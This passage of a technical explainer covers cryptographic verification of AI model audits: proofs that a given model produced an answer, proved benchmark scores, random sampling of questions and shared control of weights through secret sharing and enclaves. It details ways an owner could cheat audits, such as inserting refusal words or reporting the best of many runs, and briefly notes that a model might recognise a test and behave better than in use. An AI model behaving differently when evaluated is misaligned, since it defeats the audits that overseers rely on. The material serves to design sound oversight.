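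Anthropic's Frontier Red Team developed FlashProve with researchers at several other institutions, including EPFL and MIT. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect a routing service that swaps in another model to save money, or an attacker who tampers with the reply. The team tested it on a public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. Maverick has 400 billion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. The prover's work depends mainly on that smaller number. The weights pass through the GPU in segments, so a single H100 is enough if the machine also has about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

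The only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, proving about 110 tokens per second. It reaches that speed by handling 24 requests together, and Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that each batch takes nearly four minutes. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute. Part of the benefit of batching probably comes from the weights, since Xia and colleagues found, in proofs of fine-tuning, that the work of checking values against the committed weights hardly changed with text length.

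Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Song describes the baseline as prefill, in which a model reads a whole text at once. Writing text one token at a time usually takes more GPU time than reading it, so the multiple should be lower for answers than for prompts. At FlashProve's best speed, proving a million tokens takes two and a half hours on an H100. An owner could reduce the GPU time by proving only a few answers, as long as the evaluator chose which ones after the owner had given all the answers.

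*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the remaining time and data requirements. The owner takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. An auditor could manage this easily, but a chatbot customer would be unlikely to download 19 MB and wait 17 seconds for every reply.

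### How much of an answer FlashProve checks

FlashProve can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, including the prompt. That rules out long documents and most of the extended reasoning that current models produce.

As Solberg points out, a default proof also checks only one token, the one that greedy decoding would choose after the given text. The figure of 110 tokens per second therefore counts tokens that the model reads, most of which are not choices that the proof verifies. One token is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. For longer replies, FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token, but by a looser standard than whether it is the model's first choice.

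Neither mode checks random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers. The owner could also cut a reply short, for example to remove a harmful ending, and still supply a valid proof.

The software adds further uncertainty. Anthropic's Claude models helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the prover. An error in the prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could break the masks that hide the weights, so the prover's code is a bigger risk for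 the owner than for the evaluator.

### The integer copy and the model on sale

When Anthropic compared FlashProve's integer model with the 16-bit original, the two chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Both models saw the same preceding text at each position, so earlier differences did not cause later ones. Some of the differences presumably come from compressing the weights to 4 bits, and a different token isn't necessarily a worse one. Solberg notes that Anthropic ran no task benchmarks, so the effect on the model's abilities is unknown.

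Song's main objection to FlashProve starts from the fact that a company serves its customers the ordinary floating-point model, while the proof covers an integer copy made only for the proof. Disagreements between the two also cause the failed proofs that can leak information about the model.

The objection is much weaker if the owner serves the integer model itself, as Solberg requires for Sable, because the proof then covers exactly what the customer received. However, the customer gets a slightly different model from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Sable's version picked a different top token at 13.7% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. For two newer Qwen3 models, Sable's versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and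 within 1.7 on school mathematics.

For an audit, it matters most that the owner uses the same version of the model throughout. An evaluator who tests an integer model learns about that version, so an owner who then sells the floating-point original should have to show that the two behave alike on what the audit measured.

### Exact proofs and random spot checks

Sable departs from FlashProve by checking every step of an integer model exactly. Song's FlashProve-Next goes in the opposite direction, leaving the ordinary model unchanged and checking random samples of its work. The figures below come from tests of each system on a single GPU, but the two GPUs were of different kinds.

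| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered by the proof | An integer copy | An integer model that the owner also serves | The model as served |
| What it checks | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 | Every token of the answer, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens | Random samples of the computation and the tokens |
| Largest model in a full test | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | 32 billion weights | 0.6 billion weights |
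| Time to prove | 59 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens on its own | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds for one answer |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | About 0.01 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but the security argument for the version tested is incomplete |

Sable's advantage for an evaluator is that its proof covers the whole reply. The proof includes the stopping rule, so the owner cannot cut an answer short. It also covers random sampling, with a seed that depends on a number the client supplies. Without such a seed, an owner could generate 100 answers to a dangerous question and prove only the most cautious one. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. However, the proofs would eventually expose secret weights. Solberg proposes wrapping each proof in a second,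 zero-knowledge proof, but only parts of that layer exist so far.

FlashProve-Next records the inputs and outputs of a model's operations while the model runs normally. The owner then commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment determines which pieces to prove. For each selected piece, the proof repeats one operation on the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output lies within the rounding error expected for that operation. Errors do not build up because every check starts from recorded values. In tests on five models, honest runs passed all of the roughly 3.8 million checks.

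Random samples can miss small amounts of cheating, so Song sets thresholds for the share of the computation that may be wrong, weighted by the compute each part takes, and the share of tokens that may break the sampling rule. Both are 0.5 by default. If half the work is wrong, one sample has a 50% chance of missing it, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. A prover who can retry 2<sup>64</sup> times then succeeds with probability of about 2<sup>−41</sup>. Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in total. If someone other than the owner supplies the randomness, such as an evaluator in an audit, 153 samples are enough to keep the risk below one in a million.

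Cheating below the thresholds may pass every time, so an owner could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still have a valid proof. Song chose these thresholds to stop companies from saving money by cheating. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every piece of the record wrong, and mixing two models within one answer saves less than half the cost and requires keeping both loaded. Song also excludes some elaborate cheats designed around the checks, one of which could skip about 70% of the work of processing the earlier text.

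The default thresholds suit a customer who worries about being overcharged, but they are much too loose for a safety audit, where the owner may be willing to run the full computation and change only a few words. If the model would have answered a dangerous request, the owner could insert "I'm sorry, but" and let the real model finish the sentence. In a refusal of 40 tokens, the inserted words would make up about a tenth. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would take 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much work, and a few changed words in a longer answer would still get through. Sable's proofs would expose the insertion because they check each token. FlashProve's default proof would expose it only if the verifier asked for a separate proof at one of the inserted words.

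FlashProve-Next tries to hide the model's architecture, which owners often want kept secret but the other two treat as public in their statements. Song aims to conceal the number of layers, their width and the hidden prompts as well as the weights. For now, the public description of an ordinary model still reveals its rough dimensions.

Spot checks have not yet made proofs fast. Song's test on a model with 0.6 billion weights took longer than a FlashProve proof on a model with 400 billion, although the hardware differed. But in a talk described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign said that several groups had been closing the gap between proving and running a model over the past two years. According to the summary of the talk, real-time proofs for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

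### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that an answer is consistent with the committed weights, to whatever standard the system checks. The answer may still be false. If a model invents a medical dose, the owner can still prove that the answer came from that model. The proof is equally valid if the model helps someone build a weapon, so evaluators still have to judge safety. If the model used a search engine or another outside tool, the proof does not show that the tool returned accurate information. The proof also does not show how much computation the owner ran in total, since the owner can run other work without proving it.

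## From proved answers to proved benchmark scores

Proving individual answers is not enough to prove a claim such as "our model scores at least 80% on this test". The model's owner could still leave out questions the model got wrong, mark wrong answers as right or add up the marks incorrectly. A proof of the score must therefore fix the questions and the marking rule as well as the model, and show that the total is correct.

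### Marks and totals as equations

Suppose the owner has committed to its weights, and the evaluator has committed to 1,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. For each question, the owner proves that the committed model chose option *y*. It then has to prove the mark *s*, which should be 1 if *y* equals the correct option *a* and 0 otherwise. Two equations do most of the work:

*s*(1 − *s*) = 0 and *s*(*y* − *a*) = 0.

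The left-hand equation allows the mark *s* to be only 0 or 1. If the correct option is number 2 and the model chose number 4, the other equation becomes 2*s* = 0, so the mark must be 0. If the model chose correctly, either mark satisfies both equations. The owner can therefore mark a correct answer as 0 but cannot mark a wrong answer as 1.

That is good enough for a claim of "at least 80%". It is not good enough for a test of dangerous skills, where the owner would like a low score. In that case the owner must also supply a number *k* for which

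*k*(*y* − *a*) = 1 − *s*.

When the answer is right, the left side is zero and the mark has to be 1.

Finally, the owner adds the marks to get a total *T*. The arithmetic wraps round at a large prime, so it cannot directly express "*T* is at least 800". Instead, the owner uses a lookup table to show that *T* − 800 is a whole number from 0 to 200. The owner can reveal *T*, or only that the model reached the pass mark.

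### The 2024 demonstration

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents the first end-to-end system for proving test results on any standard kind of model. Earlier systems had proved accuracy for particular kinds of model, such as the convolutional networks used to classify images. South and colleagues convert a model from a common file format into equations, run the test at normal speed, and then prove each result. A customer can later challenge the owner to prove that some other answer came from the model with the same hash.

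They tried it on small models:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one result | Time to check it | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network (handwritten digits) | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Face generator | 1.1 million | 142 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 16 GB |
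| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of weights, which is why the face generator was about 20 times faster to prove than nanoGPT. South and colleagues found that the main limit was the size of the proving key, a file that the owner's machine needs in memory. Each nanoGPT result is one token, and proving a test of 1,000 one-token answers would have taken a single machine 32 days.

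South and colleagues describe three ways to turn the proofs of individual answers into a benchmark score. The simplest is to publish all the proofs and answers so that anyone can calculate the score. Readers can then check for things the test's designers did not plan to measure, such as whether a face-recognition system is much less accurate for women, but a rival can use the answers to train a copy of the model. The owner can also combine the proofs into one that still shows every answer. This takes more computation, and South and colleagues see little use for it outside blockchains. The third option is to add a proof that reveals only the score. This protects the answers best, but somebody has to check the scoring code, and outsiders cannot examine the results for hidden weaknesses.

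Proofs have since become practical for much larger models, but they mostly cover single answers. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, the closest method to a proved score is zkLLMPoT, which proves that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations zkLLMPoT covers on one text of 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A training objective usually measures how well a model predicts text, so proving its value still falls short of proving a benchmark score.

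### Fairness and other properties

The same method can prove a fairness statistic. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 275 of 500 women in a committed set of loan applications. The bank can prove the two counts, and therefore the gap of five percentage points, without revealing the model or any individual decision. The test data has to include each applicant's sex, which the bank may not have or may not be allowed to use.

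Luck and colleagues list nine published schemes for certifying a hidden model. Four certify accuracy and three certify group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups as in the bank example. One certifies individual fairness, meaning that similar people get similar results, and one certifies that the owner trained the model with differential privacy. The individual-fairness scheme and one of the group-fairness schemes check the model throughout deployment rather than in a single audit beforehand.

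A proof about training certifies a procedure rather than a result. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP, which proves that each training step limited the influence of every record and added the promised noise. VeriDP took between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per training example on models of up to 11.2 million weights. At that rate, millions of examples would take weeks at best on the single processor core used in the test.

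### Proving a random sample

An owner can save most of the work by proving only a random sample of the questions. Hoeffding's inequality gives the size of sample needed. If the true score on the whole test is *p*, and the score on *n* randomly drawn questions is *q*, then

Pr[|*q* − *p*| ≥ *t*] ≤ 2e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>.

For a margin of five percentage points, *t* is 0.05. Setting the right side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives *n* = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so the sample needs 738 questions. The textbook approximation gives 385. Hoeffding's bound requires more questions, but it holds exactly for any sample size and any true score, which is useful when one side has a motive to exploit an approximation.

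To show by this method that a model scores at least 80%, the owner needs 85% on the sample, or 628 right answers out of 738. A model with a true score of 82% would usually fall short, even though it is above the 80% threshold. Narrowing the margin from five points to one would take 18,445 questions, more than most tests contain. Measuring the gap in the bank's approval rates between two groups to within five points takes 1,476 applicants from each group.

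FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the model reads, so one proved answer to a full-length text of 1,024 tokens takes about 9.2 seconds of GPU time when the machine works in batches of 24. At that rate, 738 questions would take nearly two hours.

The estimates below assume one-token answers, a full-length text for each question, and the proof size and checking time that Pogorelec reports. The larger test is the size of MMLU.

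| | 738 questions | 14,042 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time on one H100 | 1.9 hours | 36 hours |
| Total size of the proofs | 13.9 GB | 264 GB |
| Checking one proof at a time on one thread | 4.3 hours | 82 hours |
| Checking 24 proofs at once, one per thread | 11 minutes | 3.4 hours |

The last row assumes that the computer has enough memory and that the checks don't slow each other down. The table leaves out the one-off commitment to the weights. Most MMLU questions should fit. In Solberg's sample of 2,000 questions, each prompt included five worked examples, and the average length was about 700 tokens. Solberg's prompts for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, averaged 1,330 tokens and would need fewer examples to fit.

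The same 738 proofs can support a much more precise score if the owner first answers all 14,042 questions without proofs and publishes the answers. Anyone can mark them, so the owner could cheat only by publishing answers that the model did not give. The evaluator then picks 738 answers at random and asks for proofs. If the owner had faked 57 answers, or 0.4% of the test, this check would catch it about 95% of the time, so the uncertainty in the score falls from 5 points to 0.4. The owner has to produce all the answers with the exact version of the model that it will use for the proofs, because an honest mismatch would look like fraud.

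### Who draws the sample

If the owner draws the sample, it will choose questions that its model gets right. Letting the owner derive the sample from a hash of its own commitment is not much better, since the owner can change the random number in the commitment and try again. With 1,000 tries, an owner whose model scores 77% could expect to find a sample of 738 questions on which the model scores about 82%.

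An evaluator who draws the sample alone could be unfair in the other direction, especially if a competitor is paying for the audit. The two sides can instead draw it together:

1. The owner commits to the model, and to its answers if it is using the stronger method above.
2. Each side commits to a random number.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample.

Neither side can steer the result as long as one of the numbers is random. Whoever reveals second could work out which questions would come up and then refuse to reveal their number, so the rules should count a refusal by the owner as a failed audit. A public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw held after the owner's commitment, avoids this problem.

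### Public, secret and later-revealed tests

With a public test, anyone can read the questions, judge whether they are any good and check the marking. The owner can also rehearse.

Proofs of inference alone can't keep a test secret from the model's owner, because the owner has to run the model on each question to build the proof. Hiding the questions requires an enclave or one of the slower cryptographic methods.

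South and colleagues consider a different kind of secret test, which the owner knows and the public does not. They point out that outsiders learn nothing from a score of 90% alone if they don't know the questions. Outsiders can learn whether a newer model is better than an older one if the owner uses the same committed test on both. Further proofs can also make a score informative by establishing facts about the questions, such as how many there are on each subject.

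A test that the evaluator reveals later is usually the best compromise. The two sides exchange commitments before the owner sees any questions, and the public sees the questions once the evaluator retires the test. However, each question can be used in only one audit of a given owner, so a bank of 14,042 questions would supply 19 audits of 738 questions each.

### Answers that need a marker

A program can mark some longer answers, for instance by comparing the last number in a solution with the right one. South and colleagues also ran nanoGPT on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If the owner publishes the proved code, an inspector can run it. To keep the code secret, the owner would have to prove every token in the right order and then prove what happened when the code ran.

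Longer answers also require more proofs. Under FlashProve's default setting, a 200-token answer takes 200 proofs, or about half an hour of GPU time, and 738 such answers would take 16 days. FlashProve's looser check on whole replies would avoid this, as would Sable for a model whose weights are public.

Marking essays, medical advice and refusals takes judgement. If a person does the marking, no proof can cover the step from answer to mark. The marker can sign each mark, and the owner can prove that the total is the sum of the signed marks, but the marker has to read the answers and everyone has to trust the marker. It helps to hide from the marker which company's model gave the answers, and to have a second person mark some of them.

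If another model marks the answers, its owner can commit to that model and prove its verdicts too. A one-word verdict suits FlashProve well if the question, the answer and the marking instructions fit into 1,024 tokens together. The proof shows that the marking model gave that verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. A company that knows which model will mark its answers could also train its own model to write answers that the marking model rates highly.

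### The best of many runs

A reported score can be too high even when every proof is valid, because the owner chose which run to report. Suppose a model's true score is 78%, and the owner tests it 20 times, each time on a fresh random sample of 738 questions. Chance moves each result by about 1.5 points, and the best of the 20 will be nearly 81% on average. The owner can get the same effect by trying different system prompts or different random seeds for the model's answers.

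Registering every run in advance would expose this. If the rules allow 20 attempts, the evaluator can also correct for them by using more questions. Keeping all 20 results within five points of the truth, at 95% confidence, takes 1,337 questions per attempt, compared with 738 if there is only one attempt. But neither measure helps with a public test, because the owner can practise in private and register only the run it expects to pass.

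When testing for dangerous abilities, the evaluator may want to know the best result from many runs. A model that succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a criminal can try 50 times. The model's owner then has a motive to report the run with the lowest score, so the committed marking rule should specify the number of attempts and how to combine their results.

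### Correct scores on the wrong test

A proof establishes that the arithmetic behind a score is correct, but not that the score predicts how the model will behave in use. South and colleagues concede that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In July 2026, Luck and colleagues found that six of the nine certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to a gap between the certificate's assumptions and how audits work in practice.

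South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could run benchmarks that never appear on the internet, to stop owners from training on the test questions. However, the owner would know the questions after one proved run.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The weights are the same in the test and in use, so the commitment matches and every proof is valid. Evaluators could make tests harder to recognise by sending the questions through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with normal requests, and asking for proofs only after receiving the answers. This works for questions that resemble what customers ask, but a request for help with a nerve agent will look unusual from any account.

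Even an honestly run test can measure the wrong thing because of a minor setting. When Solberg tested two Qwen3 models on GSM8K, they sometimes began by reasoning at length and took more than 256 tokens to reach the final number. With a limit of 256 tokens, the score would mostly have measured how often a model did this. Sable's version of the larger model did so in 527 of 1,319 answers, compared with 92 for the original. Solberg therefore raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, although a proof of the score would have been equally valid with either limit.

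## Who may approve, change or stop the computation

Whoever can change settings such as the length limit that Solberg raised can alter an audit's findings without breaking any of the protections described so far. Suppose an enclave hides the weights and the questions, releases only a total score, and attests to the model and the test code. Halfway through the audit, the owner cuts the query budget from 1,000 questions to 100, or the evaluator adds a journalist to the score's recipients. An attestation can show that the settings changed, but it does not establish who had the right to change them. Trask and colleagues made flow governance a separate component because both kinds of privacy and both kinds of verification still leave open who has the authority to modify the flow.

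### Splitting a secret between three people

Threshold secret sharing makes a secret usable only when enough people agree. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each person a single number. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

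Suppose the secret is 6, and any two of an owner, an evaluator and a regulator should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line

*f*(*x*) = 6 + 5*x*,

with all numbers wrapping round at 17. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. The owner receives *f*(1) = 11, the evaluator *f*(2) = 16, and the regulator *f*(3) = 21, which wraps round to 4. Any two of them can work back to the secret:

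| Who cooperates | Slope of the line | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and evaluator | 16 − 11 = 5 | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| Evaluator and regulator | 4 − 16 = −12, or 5 | 16 − (2 × 5) = 6 |
| Owner and regulator | 4 − 11 = −7, or 10, over two steps, so 5 per step | 11 − 5 = 6 |

Acting alone, the owner knows only that the line has the value 11 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 11, and if the secret were 7, the slope would be 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely.

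To require three people, the dealer adds a random *x*<sup>2</sup> term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve. A real encryption key is a much larger number, so it needs a larger prime than 17, but each share is still no longer than the key.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 9, the shares become 15, 7 and 16. A thief who combined the owner's old share, 11, with the evaluator's new one, 7, would calculate the wrong secret, 15. The dealer can give some people more say than others by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example of a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque, the president holds three and can sign alone.

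A dishonest dealer could hand out shares that don't lie on one line, so that different pairs of holders recover different secrets. Since 1985, cryptographers have had methods that let the holders check for this.

### Locking a model, or computing on it jointly

An owner can encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several holders. If the holders pool their shares, whoever collects them has the whole key and no longer needs the others. Shamir's cheque-signing machine avoids this by destroying the key soon after rebuilding it. An enclave can do the same with the key to a model's weights, once each holder has checked the enclave's attestation.

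*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes AI chips that would encrypt a model's weights during training. Nobody could use the model outside authorised environments until an oversight body released the key. That body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the design could require several parties to agree to the release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a related proposal from 2024, in which chips carry out instructions only after several parties have signed them. The proposal is modelled on the permissive action link, a nuclear weapon lock that requires more than one authorised person to agree.

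Once a key is inside an enclave, the holders depend on the program to use it as agreed. In secure multi-party computation, they keep their shares throughout, so the weights never exist in one place. To add two numbers, each party adds its own shares of them. If each number's shares are points on a straight line, any two of the three parties' results are enough to recover the sum.

Multiplication, however, requires all three parties in the basic version of the method, because multiplying two lines gives a curve. A language model multiplies constantly, so one absent party can halt the computation even though the other two could rebuild the secret.

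Such methods were far too slow for training large models, so Martic, Leike and colleagues tried giving each party some of the model's layers in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). One party runs the first layer and sends the result to the other, who runs the rest. This adds little computation, but a party might retrain the layers it lacks. To test this, the researchers erased parts of two image-recognition models and retrained them on the full training data. Recovering the original performance took about 40% as much computation as the original training, and partial recovery often took much less. These figures are upper limits because better retraining methods may exist. Splitting a model might therefore deter a small firm, but probably not a rival that can afford to train its own.

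*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described shared control through enclaves as hypothetical, but evaluators and AI companies have since tried it.

### One approval cycle in an enclave

OpenMined's PySyft software has handled joint approval in two trials. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 test with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using public stand-ins for each side's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes using PySyft to evaluate a Google model on outside evaluators' secret prompts.

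The cycle below combines the two trials. The details of key release come from Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the security company OPAQUE. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the standard.

1. **Proposed policy.** The evaluator writes the test code, using mock versions of the secret material if necessary. The code comes with an input policy, an output policy and a runtime policy, which together fix what it may use, who receives the result and when it may run.
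2. **Signatures.** Each side reviews the code and the policies, checks the enclave's attestation and signs. If a signature covers the exact text, nobody can change the query budget afterwards without collecting both signatures again.
3. **Key release.** The key server checks the enclave's attestation before sending the key, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The attestation must include a one-time challenge from the server, so nobody can reuse an attestation from an earlier launch.
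4. **Run.** The enclave runs the code that both sides approved. In the 2024 trial, a shared log let both sides check every action.
5. **Release of the result.** The score goes to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.
6. **Expiry.** The enclave deletes what it held and shuts down, so a further test needs a new approval. Under OPAQUE's standard, the owner can also withdraw access if the agreed conditions change.

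The side that starts the enclave gains one extra power, the ability to switch it off. An owner who hosts the machine could use this to end a test, but without seeing the score so far.

Approval is harder when the code is secret. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In the trial, Google's code relied on too many proprietary components for this method to work on all of it. One of the evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI's approval rested partly on trust in the company it was testing.

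Reviewing the code also takes time. The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but the transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest was spent writing and approving the test, even though everyone was on the same call and the test had only five rows. In *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer who worked with OpenMined reports that partners found it harder to interpret the security guarantees and agree on rules than to handle the computing. The designer's prototypes let non-technical staff read a plain description of each proposed computation and vote on it.

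When many participants each review the code, they repeat the same work. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), which covers training AI across several institutions, adds that separate reviews are inconsistent, while relying on one central reviewer creates a bottleneck and requires every participant to trust that reviewer.

### Veto, majority rule and a neutral key-holder

Both trials gave each side a veto. That protects everyone's secrets, but it can also prevent anyone from getting a result. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of experts in this kind of mathematics, could not decrypt the result of its own election because one of its three trustees had lost their part of the decryption key. The IACR's announcement, reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*, explains that the society had required all three parts so that no two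 trustees could collude. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the society decided to rerun the vote and require only two of the three parts, which gave up that protection.

More shares would have helped. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing their share, the rules compare as follows:

| Shares needed | Holders who must collude to unlock the secret | Chance that nobody can unlock it |
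|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% |

With five holders there are ten possible groups of three, however, so a conspirator has more people to approach.

Refusals are a greater problem for an audit than lost keys. As Shamir warned, a veto for every member "can paralyze the activities of the group". The table compares three ways of dividing control:

| | Mutual veto: owner and evaluator must agree | Majority rule: any three of five holders | Neutral key-holder: any two of owner, evaluator and neutral |
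|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Either side can cause it | Three holders must refuse or be absent | Two holders must refuse or be absent |
| Collusion | The two sides can agree on an easy test | Three holders can act against the other two | The neutral party can join either side against the other |
| Emergency changes | As slow as the slower side | Three holders must respond quickly | One side and the neutral party are enough |
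| Owner's power to refuse questions | Complete | None, unless two others also refuse | None, if the neutral party backs the evaluator |

Majority rule and a neutral key-holder work only if the model's owner gives up its veto in advance. It must deposit the encrypted weights and distribute the key shares before anyone proposes a question it may not want answered. Otherwise it can refuse to load the model.

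Few owners would put a model's weights in a jointly controlled enclave if the other parties could then vote to release them. Owners would find it more acceptable to set a different threshold for each kind of decision, with the enclave's program counting the signatures. If the owner and two other parties shared control, any two of them could approve a test within agreed limits, such as 1,000 questions and a single score. Changing those limits would take all three. The owner could then block a demand for full transcripts, but it could not stop the other two from asking a question that it expected its model to fail.

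In an emergency, such as the discovery of a flaw in the enclave's software, it makes sense to let any one holder stop the run but require two to restart it. But a holder could then block the computation by stopping it repeatedly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that people who share control of a system might shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless. The log should therefore record who stopped a run and why, and the rules should treat an unexplained stop by the owner as a failed audit. To avoid delays over security fixes, the parties could agree beforehand on an independent expert whose approval is enough for a temporary patch.

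A neutral key-holder has much less that could be stolen or misused than a traditional auditor does, because one share of the key reveals neither the weights nor the questions. It still has the deciding vote, so its independence matters most when the owner and the evaluator disagree.

### Collective governance of models

The same methods could govern a model's everyday use as well as its audits. Bluemke and colleagues suggest this for organisations that pool their data, computing power or staff to build a model and want to share the profits. They also suggest that an AI company could prove it is following a rule by sharing control of the model with an outside party, who would then know how and when the company used it.

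Suppose five hospitals train a diagnostic model together. They could let any hospital run it on its own patients, but require three hospitals to approve outside research and all five to approve a sale. Shared keys would stop one hospital from selling access to the locked model on its own, but the hospitals would still need a contract to divide the income from a sale.

Data can also give its holders bargaining power. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a consortium that lets a developer use its data only if the developer shares information about accidents and safety problems. The consortium would have to keep the data on its own systems and allow only approved computations. If it handed over a copy, it would lose its leverage as soon as training began.

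Deciding who should have a vote is harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities as candidates, and describes who should participate and how to divide power as open questions. In the hospital example, patients have an interest in how the model is used but hold no key unless the hospitals give them one. If a patients' group had one vote among six, the other voters could outvote it every time. Giving the group a veto would let it block research that most patients would support.

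### Contracts and escrow

Escrow is an older legal way of dividing control, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it when agreed conditions are met. The agent usually holds the whole asset, so it can leak or misuse it, whereas a holder of one share cannot. But an escrow agent can interpret an ambiguous condition, and a court can correct the agent's mistake, while no court order could have recovered the key lost in the IACR's case.

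A contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, mostly helps after a breach, while an enclave can block unapproved code from running. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) therefore presents Google's trial as an addition to the contracts and no-logging rules that had long protected outside evaluators' prompts.

Contracts can also cover behaviour that a key cannot control, such as what an evaluator says about a result. A contract could require the owner to answer each proposal within ten days and give reasons for any refusal. It could also specify who pays if a key-holder loses a share. These terms would make shared control more workable, because software that counts signatures cannot detect whether someone withheld one in bad faith.

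### Unlocked copies and the choice of key-holders

Shared keys control only the copies of a model that need those keys to run. The company that trained the model normally has an unencrypted copy, which it can run without the key-holders' approval. Chips that encrypt the weights during training would make this harder, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that such a lock would not prevent misuse inside the company, and describes it as a way to delay or control deployment.

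The locks can also fail if an attacker extracts a chip's keys. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE reports running its system on real protected chips, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead. A buyer would therefore have to test the actual machines.

Someone also has to choose the key-holders. If an owner appoints and pays the supposedly neutral party in a two-of-three scheme, the two of them can approve an easy test without the evaluator or block a hard one. *Double Blind Evals* describes a similar weakness in enclaves, whose guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude.

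Threshold control therefore partly solves the problem of overseeing the overseers. No single overseer can act alone or needs to see everything, and a log of signatures shows who approved what. But people still have to appoint the key-holders, replace them and set the threshold, and whoever does this can determine the outcome of later votes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes giving civil society organisations formal seats in the oversight of AI, access to audit logs, and the right to challenge decisions before independent review bodies. That would make collusion easier to notice, though someone would still have to decide which organisations get seats and who sits on the review bodies.

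## Trial audits and their results

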